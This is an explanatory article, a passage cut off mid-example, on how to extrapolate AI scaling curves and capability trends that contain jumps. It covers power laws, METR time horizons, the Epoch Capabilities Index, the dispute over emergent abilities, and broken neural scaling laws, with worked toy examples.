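# Extrapolating AI scaling curves and capability trends that contain sudden jumps

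## Scaling curves, capability trends and the kinds of jump they show

Extrapolation means predicting beyond the range of the inputs observed so far. In AI, a forecaster usually fits a curve to past results and extends it to a larger training run or a later year. This works as long as the process behind the results stays the same. Some AI curves contain a jump, which here means any abrupt change, such as a step up, a sudden change of slope, or a steep climb after a long flat stretch. To extend such a curve, a forecaster needs a view of what the jump was. Two forecasters with different views can fit the same points well and still make very different predictions.

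A *scaling curve* plots performance against a quantity that an experimenter deliberately increases, such as the amount of training data, the size of the model or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP). The training recipe stays the same from one point to the next. A *capability trend* plots the performance of successive AI models against their release dates. The compute, data, algorithms and developer may all differ from one model to the next.

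*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scaling curves and capability trends on one scale of capability. The scaling curves come from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and found that ten times more compute added about 0.39 units on average. The trend follows the best model at each date, which improved by 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better algorithms alone, with compute held fixed, would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. So a trend over time combines at least two causes, more compute and better algorithms, and a scaling curve for one recipe contains no information about when somebody will invent a better recipe.

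The usual formula for a scaling curve is the power law:

y = a + b·x^(−c)

Here y is an error or loss (lower is better), x is the quantity the experimenter increases, and a, b and c are constants the forecaster fits to the data. The constant a is a floor that y stays above however large x gets. The term b·x^(−c) is the gap between y and that floor, and it shrinks by a fixed factor each time x is multiplied by a given number. With c = 0.3, multiplying x by ten roughly halves the gap. When a = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, a straight line with slope −c. This is why people draw scaling curves on log-log axes and extend them as straight lines.

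When a is above zero, the line bends and flattens out, which can be hard to see early on. Suppose the loss is 1.0 at the smallest scale and 0.55 at ten times that scale. A pure power law through those two points gives 0.30 at a hundred times the scale. A curve through the same points with a floor of 0.1 gives 0.33, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. At ten thousand times the scale, the two formulas give 0.09 and 0.16, so extrapolation can go wrong even when the curve has no jump.

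### What the time horizon and the ECI measure

A capability trend needs a vertical axis, and most of the arguments about AI progress use one of two.

The first is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built it from 170 tasks. They paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length t of each task (for a few they relied on researchers' estimates). They then had each AI agent attempt every task about eight times, and fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

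probability of success = σ((log h − log t)·β)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a task's length t equals h, z is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to log h against release date and found that h doubled every 207 days. Release dates are used only in this last step, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a result of how h is constructed, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

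A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work alone. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the figure averages over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on around another third. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmark figures.

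How hard it is to extend the time horizon tenfold also depends on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data (228 tasks, 26 AIs) without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that task difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

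The task suite also limits how long a time horizon can be measured. In early 2026 METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its current suite, and it later marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Extending the trend across a change of suite calls for a little care, because Kwa and colleagues' plots show success rates jumping at the one-minute mark, exactly where one set of tasks ends and another begins.

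The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the other common axis. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, computes it from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks; Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them. The difficulty is that no model has taken all the tests, and old tests become too easy. The ECI gets round this by estimating everything at once, using the same S-shaped function:

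expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so dates and compute cannot bias it towards a smooth trend. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch refits the index with new data. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched, so a straight line in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

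### Level shifts, slope changes, thresholds and reversals

A *level shift* is a one-time step up or down, after which the curve may keep its old slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that one occurred with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

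A *slope change* is a point after which the curve rises faster or slower, without a step. Epoch AI finds one in the ECI frontier around April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

In a *steep threshold*, most of the rise happens over a short stretch of the input, with little movement before or after it. Epoch's fit for ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has this shape: the expected score goes from 25% at an ECI of 140 to 72% at 150. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same estimated difficulty but a shallower slope, goes from 39% to 59% over the same interval. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 15.5 points a year that is ten months in one case and more than two years in the other, for the same models improving at the same pace. (How far the choice of score makes or hides jumps is a subject of its own,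 and the next section takes it up.)

A *non-monotone* curve reverses direction. The standard example is double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises around the size where it is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Trends over time can dip too. In Epoch's table, Claude 2 scores 119.2 and its successor, Claude 2.1, scores 117.8, although the uncertainty intervals overlap so heavily that the drop may be noise. Epoch's frontier cannot dip because it is a running maximum of the scores.

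All of these terms describe the shape of a curve. A *structural break* is a change in the process that generates the data, so that one set of parameters no longer fits the whole series. The ARC-AGI curve is steep but contains no structural break, because a single formula with constant parameters produces all of it. A change in the testing can also put a jump into a series while the AI models improve smoothly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 forum post, raises this possibility for the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the ECI and the time horizon and might come from a measurement artefact common to the two.

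### Three questions, and six points to try them on

When a curve seems to jump, a forecaster has to ask whether a jump has happened, what follows it, and whether another will come. People often confuse these questions. The first is about the past, and more data and statistical tests for breaks can settle it. It also gets the most attention. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, recommends monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. But detecting a jump doesn't show whether the curve will return to its old slope or take up a new one, and even knowing that wouldn't tell the forecaster when the next jump will come.

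The Mythos case shows that even the second question is hard to answer, because a few additional points turned an apparent level shift into an apparent slope change. With public models only, a step followed by the old pace was a defensible reading. Thezvi argues that this reading fails once the plot includes Anthropic's unreleased models, because the later points lie on a steeper line. METR had access to those models for a study published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is.

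A toy example has six observations, at x = 0 to 5, and the task is to predict y at x = 8. Later sections will try other methods on it.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed y | 10 | 12 | 14 | 26 | 28 | 30 | ? |
| One least-squares line | 8.6 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 31.4 | **45.1** |
| Two lines of slope 2 with a level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 26 | 28 | 30 | **36** |

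The least-squares line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. It passes through the average point (x = 2.5, y = 20) with a slope of 80/17.5, or about 4.57, so at x = 8 it reaches 20 + 4.57 × 5.5 = 45.1. It fits well, accounting for 91% of the variance in y. Alternatively, y may always rise by 2 per unit of x, with a single extra increase of 10 between x = 2 and x = 3. In that case, y rises from 30 at x = 5 to 36 at x = 8.

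Both forecasts depend on an assumption about what the step was, so the second method's exact fit does not make its forecast right. Fitting a single line treats the step as part of ordinary growth and spreads it over the whole range, so the forecast includes more growth of the same kind. Fitting a pair of lines treats the step as a one-off, so the forecast assumes that nothing similar happens before x = 8. If steps of 10 arrive every three units, the next one falls between 5 and 6 and the true value at x = 8 is 46, close to the single line's forecast. Six points with one step in them are not enough to tell which assumption is right. Only knowledge of what caused the step could settle it, for instance whether it was a change of test or the first of several new training methods.

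### Prediction intervals and the noise they assume

The choice of fit matters much less for *interpolation*, which is prediction inside the range of the data. At x = 4.5, the two fits give 29.1 and 29.0. They differ more close to the step. At x = 2.5, the single line gives 20, and the other fit gives 15 or 25 depending on which side of the step the point falls. Observations on both sides constrain an interpolated value, but an extrapolated value has observations on only one side, so it depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

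Forecasters usually attach a *prediction interval* to a forecast, a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. For the single line, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 31 to 59 at x = 8. This includes 36, but only because the formula assumes the line is correct and treats the step as random scatter around it. For the pair of lines, with the position of the step taken as known, the same formula gives exactly 36 with an interval of zero width, because the lines fit the data without error. That certainty is not credible. A prediction interval measures only the uncertainty that remains once the forecaster has accepted a model, so it leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model, which caused the nine-point disagreement here.

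The formula also assumes *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) noise. This means that the error at one point carries no information about the error at the next, and that all the errors come from the same distribution, so no stretch of the data is noisier than another. The single line's errors in the toy example do not look like this. From left to right they are 1.4, −1.1, −3.7, 3.7, 1.1 and −1.4. They fall by about 2.5 from each point to the next, except in the middle, where the step makes them jump.

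Real AI measurements also violate the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues note that the errors in different models' time horizons are highly correlated, because all the models face the same tasks and an easy sample of tasks inflates every model's horizon. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption behind the basic fit "certainly wrong", but add that the success curves may still be sound.

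Kwa and colleagues estimated a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time by resampling the tasks and runs. This interval reflects how well the data determine a single slope, but it doesn't account for the slope changing. Over three years, the two ends of the interval imply growth by factors of 97 and 24. The same paper raised the possibility that the trend had sped up in 2024, which Ho and colleagues summarise as a move from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Three years at the faster rate would give growth by a factor of 512.

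## How the choice of score creates or hides a jump

A jump in a plot of AI progress can come from the AI models or from the way they were scored. Researchers first debated this over "emergent abilities" in scaling curves. That debate began in 2022 and is still open.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, performance stays at the level of random guessing over several orders of magnitude and then climbs. For example, on a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until it reached about 10^23 FLOP.

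Anyone who extended the flat part of such a curve would have predicted continued failure. Something similar happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance after seeing one worked example, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general architecture and about eight times the compute.

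Wei and colleagues had already noticed that scoring could be part of the explanation. If a long answer counts as correct only when every character matches, many small improvements can add up before the score rises. On six of the tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The loss fell as models grew, even among models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because sharp rises also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

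In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the scorer accepts an answer of n tokens only if all of them are right. Then:

probability of a correct answer = p^n

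Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the formula gives curves that look like the published ones. For a 20-token answer, it gives the following results.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes six wrong tokens from the average answer but moves the score by only about one percentage point. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes just 1.8 wrong tokens and lifts the score from 12% to 82%. Small tests can hide the early progress completely. On a 50-question test, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would score zero more often than not, and would seem unable to do the task at all.

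The formula also implies that longer answers delay the climb without making it steeper. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in model size N, so that p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)) for constants c and a. Then p^n = exp(−n·(N/c)^(−a)). Multiplying the loss by n has the same effect as dividing N by a fixed factor, so on a logarithmic axis the curve for a longer answer is the same curve moved to the right. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, reaching a given score takes a model about 21,000 times larger for a 20-token answer than for a one-token answer. How sudden the climb looks depends partly on how many sizes researchers test. OpenAI offered four models of the GPT-3 family, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

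Schaeffer and colleagues had those four models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. The curves became smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance. This is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on plain accuracy.

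"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the emergent cases that Jason Wei had annotated by hand were scored with either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that these metrics create the jumps, because if most of the tests use them, most jumps would appear under them anyway.

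The rescoring experiments are better evidence because they hold the outputs fixed. For LaMDA, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared. They also created a jump by changing the score for small networks that reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when an image counted as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. They did not claim that every emergent ability is an illusion created by the choice of score.

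Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained when they switched to continuous scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets at intervals during training. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size or compute. On eight datasets, performance rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

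Du and colleagues tried two continuous scores on the exam questions. The probability given to the right option began to improve at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but at the threshold it was still no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. So part of a smooth Brier curve can come from a model learning to spread its probability evenly across the options, before it knows any answers. This may also be true of some of LaMDA's smooth curves.

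The thresholds Du and colleagues found are changes in slope, since performance climbs gradually once the loss is low enough. The 2.2 threshold doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. They checked continuous scores only on the exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the thresholds on the mathematical problems.

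More recent work has not settled the matter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but none of these is a score on a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether the term should apply to an ability that jumps on a yes-or-no score but rises smoothly on a finer one. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the answer depends on both the score's mathematical form and how the score relates to mastery of the task.

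A forecaster doesn't need to decide whether a jump counts as "emergent". If users need every digit of a sum to be right, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and its jump is real for them. The finer score is useful if it helps predict that jump. But anyone can find a scale that straightens a rising curve once all the points are in, so a smooth curve found afterwards is weak evidence that the jump was predictable. Prediction was part of the original claim about emergence. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, which Wei wrote a year after the first paper, lists the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as the first reason why emergence is notable.

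### Flat ends and stretched units

Capability trends have a similar problem, even when each benchmark gives partial credit, because the S-shaped curve that links ability to score is flat at both ends. For example, in an invented series of five AIs, each AI has twice the time horizon of the one before, and each doubling adds 1 to the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure).

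| AI | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, minutes | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Gain in minutes | – | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Gain in doublings | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 |

Progress accelerates when measured in minutes, is steady when measured in doublings, and speeds up and then slows down when measured in success rates. Somebody with only the success rates might report a breakthrough at C and a slowdown at E, although the number of doublings rose steadily throughout. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes this point with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't measure how much better. People still plot such scores over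 time and look for speed-ups and inflection points.

The time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but its units can stretch as well. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a case of this. Their refit of METR's data uses the model

log-odds of success = α_j − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is the ability of AI j, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is a constant shared by all the AIs. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces that can flatten out but never fall. All 26 AIs share the same f, so it describes the tasks and converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's own fit uses a straight line for f. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, which did no better than the straight line.

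Outside the flat stretch, the fitted f is close to straight. An AI's 50% horizon is roughly the task length at which f equals the AI's ability, so where f is flat, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that difficulty normally rises by 1 unit per doubling of task length but by only 0.2 units in the flat stretch, and that AIs gain 1 unit of ability every six months. Going from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings, which would take about 23 months at the normal slope but less than five in the flat stretch. The trend in horizons would show something very like a level shift even though ability grew at a constant rate.

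A flexible curve always matches the data used to fit it at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks left out of the fit. They sorted METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Keeping each family together ensured that the model never predicted a task after training on closely related ones. They used four scores, two for the predicted probabilities in general and two that directly measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways. The shared spline did better than the straight line on all 12 combinations of score and weighting, as did a second version of the model that also allows for correlated runs.

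The evidence is strongest when all the AIs are pooled. Much of the spline's improvement over the straight line comes from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the correction mostly changes how to interpret results from the GPT-4 era. It is also a reason for caution about the future, because METR's tasks only go up to about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that.

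Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α_j directly. After rescaling, the abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do. METR's trend line may therefore reflect ability on the task suite better than it reflects time horizons as METR defines them.

### Whether capability has natural units

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critics of the time horizon, suggested that a measurement artefact lies behind the 2024 acceleration. He goes further than they do, arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has units that mean the same amount everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. A loose connection between test and ability is enough to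 rank people or AIs, but measuring the size of the gap between them requires a nearly exact one.

Lewis first applies this to the ECI, which uses a logistic curve to convert a rise from 27% to 50% into about 1 unit and a rise from 27% to 88% into about 3. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well. The calculation also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once shifted and stretched. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

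The time horizon has familiar units, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to it. He found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the unweighted share of METR's tasks that an AI completes, with the horizon doubling for about every 6 percentage points. He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything that led up to Opus 4.5. He finds this absurd, though he grants that horizons in that range are very uncertain.

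When a task counts as finished only if every step is right, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an AI can finish. An AI that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 0.999, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. The improvement is 0.9 percentage points when measured per step and tenfold when measured by task length, and it is hard to say which measure gives its real size.

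An artificial acceleration can arise in the same way. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If a longer task is a chain of short steps, success on it responds more sharply to ability, so AIs that improve steadily will seem to speed up once they reach the longer tasks. For the ECI, Lewis points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, about when developers began to release models trained for that kind of work, so the index may have shifted towards what the new models did best. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones, which fits his explanation but doesn't rule out a real acceleration.

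One reader asked Lewis why he doubted that benchmarks share a curve shape, and what evidence would count against his view. The reader proposed recomputing the ECI with other curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model, to see whether the speed-up remained. Lewis replied that benchmarks for chess puzzles and for coding have no obvious reason to share a shape, and that the data are too sparse and noisy to single out the logistic curve. But he expected the speed-up to survive other curves, and to weaken only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not treat its survival as proof of a real acceleration, but its disappearance would be much stronger evidence against one. Lewis thus largely concedes that benchmark performance has been rising faster, and doubts only what this shows about capability in a broader sense.

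### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about a trend stay true on any scale. Let y be capability on one scale and z = g(y) on another, where g is smooth and always increasing. If one model scores higher than another on the first scale, it also does so on the second. If a model passes some level in March, it passes the corresponding level in March on every scale. The choice of scale therefore doesn't change when AI reaches the thresholds that matter in use, such as being able to finish a given job unaided often enough for a company to rely on it.

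Rates of progress do not survive. With primes for rates of change over time (and, for g, with respect to y), the slope and curvature on the new scale are

z′ = g′(y)·y′

z″ = g″(y)·(y′)² + g′(y)·y″

Changing the scale changes the size of the slope but not its sign. It can also change the sign of the curvature, so a series can accelerate on one scale and slow down on another, as happens with the five AIs.

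A suitable smooth change of scale can completely remove a gradual bend in a trend, but not a sharp break. Rescaling a score y to g(y) multiplies the slope by g′(y), which is the same just before and just after the break, so a slope that doubles on one scale doubles on every smooth rescaling. The choice of scale can explain a sharp break only if the scale itself bends sharply at that exact point, as it might where METR's two sets of tasks join. With a few noisy points, though, it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual bend.

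A forecast of when AIs will reach a threshold is less reliable than a record that they have reached it. Suppose developers released the five AIs six months apart. A straight line in doublings predicts that the horizon will reach 16 hours one year after E's release, while a straight line in minutes, drawn through D and E, predicts three years. The two forecasters agree about every past result and would agree that the threshold had been reached, but each assumes that progress is steady on a different scale.

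## Curves with breaks built into the formula

No smooth change of scale can remove a sharp break, so a forecaster who expects a break needs a formula whose curve can bend. Researchers have built such formulas by adding constants to the power law. Each added constant allows a new shape but requires more data to estimate.

### The forms M1 to M4

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) compared four formulas. Here y is an error or loss that falls as x grows, and y₀ is its value for random guessing, which they fixed in advance.

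| Form | Formula | Constants to fit | Shape as x grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b·x^(−c) | 2 | Falls towards zero, in a straight line on log-log axes |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(−c) | 3 | Falls, then flattens towards a floor at a |
| M3 | y = b·(1/x + g)^c | 3 | Like M1 at first, then flattens towards a floor at b·g^c |
| M4 | (y − a)/(y₀ − y)^α = b·x^(−c) | 4 | Can stay near y₀ for a while, then falls, then flattens towards a |

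In M2, the gap between the curve and its floor shrinks as x^(−c), while in M3 it eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/x, whatever c is.

On ordinary axes, M1, M2 and M3 always fall fastest at the beginning. A curve that stays flat at chance level and then drops has an inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to level off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses the second derivatives of these three forms to show that none of them can have an inflection point.

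M4 can. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues started from a weighted average of the chance level y₀ and the floor a, in which the weight moves from y₀ to a as x grows. They then added the exponent α so that α = 0 gives back M2. With α = 1, the formula becomes

y = a + (y₀ − a)/(1 + x^c/b)

which is the logistic S-curve again, with log x on the horizontal axis. For example, with y₀ = 0.75, a = 0.25, b = 1 and c = 2, the error falls slowly at first, falls fastest at x = 0.58 and then levels off. But M4 allows only one such drop. It also can't describe double descent, because the formula gives exactly one x for each y, so the curve can never return to a level it has left.

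Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also argued that forecasters should judge a formula by its errors at values of x larger than those it was fitted to. In their image classifier example, M2 curves with exponents c from about 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the results up to 500 million training examples almost equally well. The best fit had c = 0.24, but the results between 1 and 2 billion examples matched c = 0.40 better.

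They measured error by the RMSLE, the root mean squared error of the logarithm of the prediction, as later papers also do. An RMSLE of 0.01 means that predictions are typically off by about 1%. They fitted each curve to the points up to half its largest x and scored the forecasts on the rest. M4 did best on more than 70% of 72 image-classification tasks, but M2 came close to it in language modelling and M3 equalled it on tasks from BIG-Bench.

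### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero and colleagues borrowed a more flexible curve from astrophysics. Their *broken neural scaling law* is a broken power law with any number n of breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ᵢ means that the n factors, one per break, are multiplied together. With no breaks, the formula is M2. The constants are:

- a, the limit that y approaches if the last segment keeps falling.
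- b, the height of the first segment.
- c₀, the steepness of the first segment on log-log axes. If the curve starts flat at chance level, c₀ is zero and b is the chance level minus a.
- dᵢ, the value of x at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ, the change in steepness at break i. A positive value makes the curve fall faster, and a negative one makes it flatten or turn upwards.
- fᵢ, the width of the bend. Small values give a sharp corner.

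The factor for break i is close to 1 when x is well below dᵢ, so it has almost no effect there. When x is well above dᵢ, the factor is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the exponent. The middle of the bend, where (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) rises from 0.1 to 10, covers a factor of 100^fᵢ in x. That is an increase of about 60% if fᵢ = 0.1 and a hundredfold increase if fᵢ = 1.

With n breaks, the formula has 3 + 3n constants. A level shift takes two breaks, one where the steep stretch begins and one where it ends, so it needs nine constants. The toy series from the first section (10, 12, 14, 26, 28, 30) has only six points, too few to determine them.

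To fit the law, Caballero and colleagues first try a grid of values for all the constants, then start a least-squares search from the best combination. They hold back the last few points of the fitting data and choose the number of breaks that best predicts them. They use the same test to decide whether to discard early points that lie before a sharp break. Discarding the first three points of the toy series leaves 26, 28 and 30. The only M2 curve through these is y = 20 + 2x, which gives 36 at x = 8. This matches the earlier forecast from two lines with a level shift and rests on the same assumption.

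With enough breaks, the law can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence that it will extrapolate well. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on held-out points from the curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had used. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks (50 of 72), with M4 next at 14%. It was also best on 75% of the language tasks (15 of 20), where no other form was best on more than 10%.

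The gains were sometimes large. In one test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the RMSLE was 0.127 for M2, 0.031 for M4 and 0.007 for the broken law. But extra flexibility can also increase the error. In one test on Caltech101, a smaller set of photographs, the RMSLE was 0.08 for the plain power law and 0.19 for the broken law.

These results come from the people who proposed the formula, and the forecasts reach only about twice as far as the fitted data. The paper also shows good forecasts more than ten times beyond the data, and in one case more than 100,000 times, but only for individual curves. GPT-3's developers had published scores for eight model sizes, and Caballero and colleagues fitted the seven smallest to predict the largest. Fitting even a one-break curve to seven points leaves very little data to check it. Caballero and colleagues say that for many other tasks,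 where scores vary more between training runs, a forecaster would need considerably more than seven sizes.

The fit also produces a single curve with no prediction interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out this limitation in M4 too. A later section compares these forms with Bayesian methods.

A follow-up by Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, handles several inputs at once, such as model size, data and training steps. It was best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, again in their own comparison. Three of its rivals were simplified versions of the same formula, and with enough breaks all four can approximate the same curves. The simplest, a direct extension of the 2022 law without its floor, was best on 2 image tasks and no language tasks. So the improvement came mainly from restrictions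 built into the formula, for instance on how performance worsens when a model overfits, rather than from extra flexibility.

### Why the data must almost reach the break

The broken law describes a jump well once there are data on both sides of it, but predicting the jump from earlier data alone is much harder. In the 2022 paper, Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add four-digit numbers. The training sets had between 144 and 1,008 examples, and each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs with different random starts. The curve breaks at about 415 examples. To extrapolate it accurately, they needed points from training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break.

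Random variation between runs is part of the reason. To remove it, they generated noiseless points from the formula, which imitates averaging infinitely many runs. Even then they needed points from at least 415 examples, so the data had to reach the break.

A simple example shows why. Let a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0 and f = 0.1, so that the curve starts flat at 1 and has one sharp break. Curve A breaks at 415 with a slope change of 1, and curve B breaks slightly later, at 445, with a slope change of 2.

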